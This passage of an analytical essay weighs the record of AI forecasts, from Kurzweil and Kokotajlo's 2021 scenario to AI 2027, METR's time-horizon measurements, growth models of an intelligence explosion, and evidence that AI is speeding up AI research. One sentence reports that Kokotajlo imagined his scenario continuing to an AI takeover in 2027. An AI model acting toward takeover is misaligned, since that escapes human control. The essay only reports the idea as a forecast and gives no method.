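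The technology commentator Ed Zitron made claims that are easier to check, and most of those Luu checked were wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning most resembles Kurzweil's, because both use numbers that do not support their conclusions. Zitron is only one sceptic, and Luu chose him because people cite him so often, so his record does not discredit more careful critics.

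Older sceptics did much better. Someone who had said every year from 1956 to 2005 that human-level AI was more than ten years away would have made fifty correct forecasts in a row. But "not yet" is an easy forecast to get right for a technology that takes seventy years, and fifty successes do not show that the forecaster would notice when the situation changed. Hubert Dreyfus went further and gave reasons why the hand-written rules of his day would disappoint, which they did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers both his criticism and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer.

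### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history were true, and continued year by year to 2026. He fully expected events to diverge from it quickly, and challenged anyone who criticised it with hindsight to show an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021.

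The scenario correctly predicted several developments and roughly when they would happen. It has companies turning language models into chatbots in 2022, followed in 2023 by wild excitement and training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants start to do serious economic work.

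*Evaluating What 2026 looks like so far* (2025) grades 35 statements from the first three years.

| Year | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct statements falls from 78% to 44%, as expected when each year builds on guesses about the one before. One person graded the statements in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some statements, such as "the hype is building", were very easy to satisfy. But the scenario also put the largest training run by 2024 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to what outside researchers later estimated.

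Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that both happened in 2022. He also mistakenly expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games. He discussed other misses in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. New chip factories took longer than he had expected, and he now says he was probably wrong that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political territories, each with its own software. He was also too pessimistic in places. His forecast for 2023 showed no sign of self-driving cars, but the company Waymo was selling driverless rides in three American cities by the end of 2024.

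The scenario was much more accurate about technology than about society, as Carrico might have predicted. It is still the most impressive forecast in this debate, because it is detailed, early and mostly right about the order of events. However, it stops before the events that would make it a singularitarian forecast. Kokotajlo has since said that he imagined the story continuing with an AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity by 2029. His correct forecast of the move from chatbots to assistants is some evidence that he understands the field, but a takeover requires several further steps that nobody has yet seen happen.

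### Why any verdict is uncertain

Readers tend to agree with vague statements. A reader of *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier post by Armstrong, proposed a good way to measure this. Some raters would judge a prediction such as "technology X will be ubiquitous" and others would judge its opposite, without knowing who wrote it. If 60% of each group called their statement true, the total would be 120%, and the extra 20 points would measure how far the wording lets raters interpret the prediction as they like.

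Many predictions can also amount to very few independent tests. Armstrong's 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements about 2019, and rated all five false. All five described convincing virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, so one big mistake about virtual reality made at least five of Kurzweil's predictions false. A single event can also raise a score. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but briefly true in 2020 because of a pandemic unrelated to his reasons, so a judge who scored the list one year later would have given him two more successes.

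Selective memory affects which forecasters people cite. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites the Olympiad result and Kokotajlo's scenario as evidence that the record on AI capabilities favours the enthusiasts over many of their critics. In those two cases it clearly does. But people remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it turned out well. If a hundred people had written such scenarios and each had a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. Very few people wrote anything so detailed in 2021, however, which makes luck a weaker explanation. Enthusiasts have also been wrong, and Kokotajlo says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was too optimistic about when general AI would arrive.

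Tests and contests since 2021 show that cautious forecasters underestimated AI systems' abilities in that period. This evidence covers only a few years of one technology's history, and Simon and Minsky had earlier overestimated how quickly the same technology would advance.

### Does success with AI carry over to ageing and nanotechnology?

Kurzweil's own record suggests that it does not carry over well. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had looked at the lists for 2009 and 2019 found his software predictions much better than those about hardware and biology. Live captions and translation apps arrived, if late, but carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon chips. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted unbounded lifespans by 2011. In 2003 he predicted that the drugs James Watson had spoken of, which would let people eat without gaining weight, would arrive in five to ten years, but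 nobody had one by 2013. Drugs such as semaglutide have since transformed the treatment of obesity, but they work largely by making people want to eat less.

The results of the 2022 tournament support the same conclusion. The same superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture, so shifting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made the energy ones worse. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Accuracy on the first 38 questions is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about the distant future.

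The fields differ because AI development has few physical delays to slow progress. A developer can test a new model within days and release it to millions of people at once. A researcher testing a treatment for ageing has to wait for people to age, and someone designing a molecular factory has to build machines that nobody has built before. If AI does speed up that work, a forecaster still has to estimate by how much, and a correct forecast about the Olympiad doesn't provide that estimate.

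## Do current forecasts of superhuman AI meet these standards?

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario ended well short of superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how superintelligence might arrive. A fictional American company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Developers race ahead in one ending and slow down in the other. The stated goal of the scenario was predictive accuracy.

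The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year, though many readers took it as a prediction for that year. Their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029, and smaller chances for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, with only a one in five chance, and the median is 2029. In January 2026 the authors corrected press reports on this point, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. They were right about what they had forecast, but the misunderstanding was easy to foresee because they had put the year in the title and told the story without odds.

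### From task lengths to dates

The authors relied heavily on measurements by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. The AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. A system with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the system may need only minutes.

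By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best systems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

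A forecaster needs a target and a doubling time to turn a horizon into a date. Suppose an AI system succeeds 80% of the time at two-hour tasks, and that automating all coding would take the same reliability on tasks that fill a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. That takes 40 months if it doubles every four months, and 70 months if it doubles every seven.

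Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the doublings might get faster. People can work on projects of any length, so an AI system that could match them at everything would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. In one version of their model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the first ten take 26 months in total, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

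The blogger titotal criticized this curve in June 2025. Its main problem is that it reaches infinity by nearly the same date wherever it starts. If the system in the example could manage only two-second tasks, it would reach the 2,000-hour target in 36 months instead of 26. With steady four-month doublings, the same change would lengthen the time from 40 months to 87. METR's measurement of present ability therefore has little effect on a forecast that uses the accelerating curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the historical data poorly and had little evidence to support it.

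Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted some of these criticisms but defended the idea that doublings would speed up. He also reasonably pointed out that the team had never simply adopted the model's output, which was December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded much of the argument, writing that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get vastly different dates.

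Some of the disagreement over *AI 2027* existed within the project from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timeline forecast, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has revised its dates several times, in both directions.

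| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | n/a | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | n/a |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestones are different. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The second test is harder, so the difference in years understates Lifland's change from mid-2030 to 2027.

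The forecast dates moved later in the winter of 2025–26. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo commented that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had kept to METR's faster recent trend. He also cut the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the horizon to a third saves 1.6 doublings, so about six months of the revision came from an impression rather than a measurement.

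In August the group added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If they work u times as fast with AI as without it, the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put u at 2 and the doubling time of u − 1 at five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the starting value of u is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 4, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The automated coder would arrive in 13 months if u is now 4, and in 33 months if it is 1.2.

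In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change on 10 November, five days after METR published a study of Anthropic. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

### When does a feedback loop explode?

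Everything in the scenario after the automation of coding depends on AI systems improving AI research, which in turn improves AI systems. Economists have a simple model of research that covers this case. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it does per unit of computing, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = E^p · A^(−b)

Here the exponent p measures the returns to effort. If p is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.4, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth from the same effort by about 24%.

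Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice as much effort, so E rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(p − b). Growth speeds up only if p is larger than b. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into

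1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years

If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and growth slows for ever.

| Improvement in software | p = 0.6, b = 0.4 | p = b | p = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
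| Without limit | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

The fastest and slowest columns differ by less than three years after five doublings and by more than ninety after twenty. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 also delays the singularity from 7.7 years to 15, and at 0.6 there is no singularity. Researchers cannot yet measure either exponent that precisely.

Nobody who works with the model expects infinite progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that the curve would become vertical only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrank towards zero. In the first column of the table, the 21st doubling takes 23 days and the 41st takes less than a day and a half, while developers need weeks or months to train and test a large model. A fixed delay therefore rules out the mathematical singularity. It does little to ease worries about the first thousandfold improvement,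 and Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

The mathematics also limits how early anyone could predict the explosion. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model progress as a series of separate ideas that arrive at random times, so the explosion has a range of possible dates. With published estimates of p = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and software quality initially improving fast enough to double in 4.5 months, the smooth version of the model explodes in about 17 months. They stress that this is an illustration, not a forecast.

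They then ask how many ideas an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the number is roughly

n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the idea rate after each idea. If each idea improves the software by 1%, the observer needs about 130 of them, which takes six or seven months at the illustrative pace. If each improves it by 10%, about 29 are enough, but they take around 11 months, by which time two thirds of the wait is over. This observer knows the starting rate exactly and sees every idea as it arrives. Real observers see an occasional model release and a few benchmark scores, so they would need longer. Nor does the explosion's date get relatively more certain as it approaches. A forecaster whose range is plus or minus 30% with a year to go still has a range of plus or minus 30% with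 a month to go.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that such growth would last long enough to matter. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence and that its supporters have not supplied it. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run out. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

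The main evidence for the point about ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

This shows that b is greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that p be greater than b. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Since growth stayed roughly steady, p must have been about five times b. Chip design would have easily met this condition if better chips had supplied more chip designers. In the whole American economy, research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity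 roughly tripled, so p was only about a third of b, too low for an explosion. Bloom and colleagues' findings can thus support either side, depending on which field AI research most resembles.

Thorstad's objection about slow steps is harder to answer, because the simple equation leaves them out. The equation treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency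 improves, and the same computers have to cover more work if only the share of tasks grows.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability and efficiency, both of which must be above one for an intelligence explosion. The return on capability, based partly on METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ tenfold. The model ignores possible shortages of computing for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. But the results show that someone confident of either outcome needs better data on efficiency than anyone has published.

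### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until 2026 the argument was mostly about what would happen once AI could do research. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for these effects, with access to internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

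Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

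METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

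A doubling of overall progress would imply that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate their speed-up. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Improving software takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figure, Cotra estimates that researchers are working four to nine times as fast. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because the easy ideas are also being used up sooner.

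Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The match is weak support, because both numbers are rough and people judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but no comparable experiment has shown that people now judge their effects more accurately. Sceptics could also use Cotra's calculation, because if a tenfold increase in researchers' speed only doubles progress, further speed-ups bring steeply diminishing returns.

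AI appears to complete much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmark trends imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons, the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability, extrapolated from benchmark scores with those observed inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times too long for both. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing much more slowly than the trend. If so, the delay is getting longer.

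METR has found a similar gap between kinds of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon tests. AI systems continued to improve exponentially at work that a computer can mark (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but they did worse at work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. This matters for the feedback loop because choosing what to investigate is much more like designing a test than passing one.

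Even if progress has doubled in speed, an explosion in the growth model requires the rate to keep rising, and a single step up to a faster steady rate would not produce one. Epoch AI, a research group, tested how well different curves predicted data left out of the fit, and found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the effect of this one new method may run out. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent tenfold yearly growth in horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so easily. METR's measurements showed no such slowdown by November 2026. One year of faster progress at one company is consistent with either a single step or the start of a continuing rise, and Li and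 colleagues' result suggests that it will take many more months to tell which is happening.

### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks sceptics should change what they are sceptical about. In the November 2026 essay mentioned above, he describes three claims that many people in AI safety accept: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at virtually everything, and that these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams doubts the speed and the scale, partly because changes that large and fast almost never happen. But he finds no conclusive argument against them, and says the best sceptical arguments do not cast doubt on the direction.

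Williams's argument is a useful correction to critics who still deny that AI systems can do what they plainly do. METR's findings fit it well. Its study suggests that AI is helping to build AI, and its open-ended tests suggest that the help is uneven. Williams also sensibly concludes that a society cannot plan as if the faster forecasts were certainly wrong.

Getting the direction right is a very weak test of a forecast, though. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of machines that could do any human work had the direction right and still failed. In the growth model, a difference in speed can also be a difference in kind. Someone who thinks b is larger than p expects AI to improve AI research, but expects each round of improvement to achieve less than the one before. Someone who expects an explosion agrees with them about the direction but disagrees about nearly everything that matters.

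### The forecasts against the seven standards

The AI Futures Project makes some claims that anyone can check, such as the many numerical predictions in *AI 2027* about benchmarks, spending and computing. Its headline milestones are harder to check, because they depend on what a company would prefer in a choice that involves firing all its researchers, which it will probably never face. The project also changed its milestone from coder to researcher, which makes its record harder to follow.

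The group publishes each forecaster's probabilities separately. The scenario itself included none, which is why so many people read the most likely year as the expected one.

It does much less well on testing its method against new data. The August model was tested within three months and did badly. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's report implies a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone, assuming AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. That is a proper way to update a trusted model, but a model that assigned such a low probability to what apparently happened is a poor guide to what happens next, and the group could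 not say with confidence why it had been wrong.

The same surprise suggests that the ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond based the width of theirs on thousands of past forecasting errors, while the AI Futures Project adjusts its own largely by judgement. In August, for example, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unknown mistakes. One event that was given a 4% chance does not prove the ranges are too narrow, and METR's estimate may be too high. Nobody has enough past forecasts of this kind to say how much wider the ranges should be.

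These forecasts are better on causes than almost anything else in the singularitarian literature. The forecasters explain how coding, research skill and computing feed into progress, and they publish a model whose numbers readers can change, so a critic can dispute one assumption at a time. They are less careful about how much of their evidence is independent. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave almost the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three. The November update lists several more methods, most of which point to 2027. These methods rely heavily on the same METR report, Anthropic's figures on automation and its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so an error in those sources would shift the results together.

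Adoption receives much less attention in the forecasts. Leaving it out is reasonable for the superhuman researcher milestone, because such a system could speed up work inside its own laboratory without waiting for customers. But adoption can't be left out if the date for "AIs that can automate all white-collar work" is read as the date when white-collar jobs will end. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. The forecasts state this condition clearly, but it is the kind of "if" that Nordmann found people dropping when they repeat a forecast.

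The group does far better than most forecasters and nearly all critics at publishing scores for its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. After METR's report, they estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. They grade their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, and the result depends on how they combine them. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But they used the less flattering figure as their headline and explained why, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate it.

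Critics of these forecasts have mostly made fewer predictions that can be scored. Thorstad's paper gives no probability for an intelligence explosion, so his judgement can't be scored against what happens. FutureSearch did better by predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors thought, and readers will be able to tell in the next few years whose forecast was closer.
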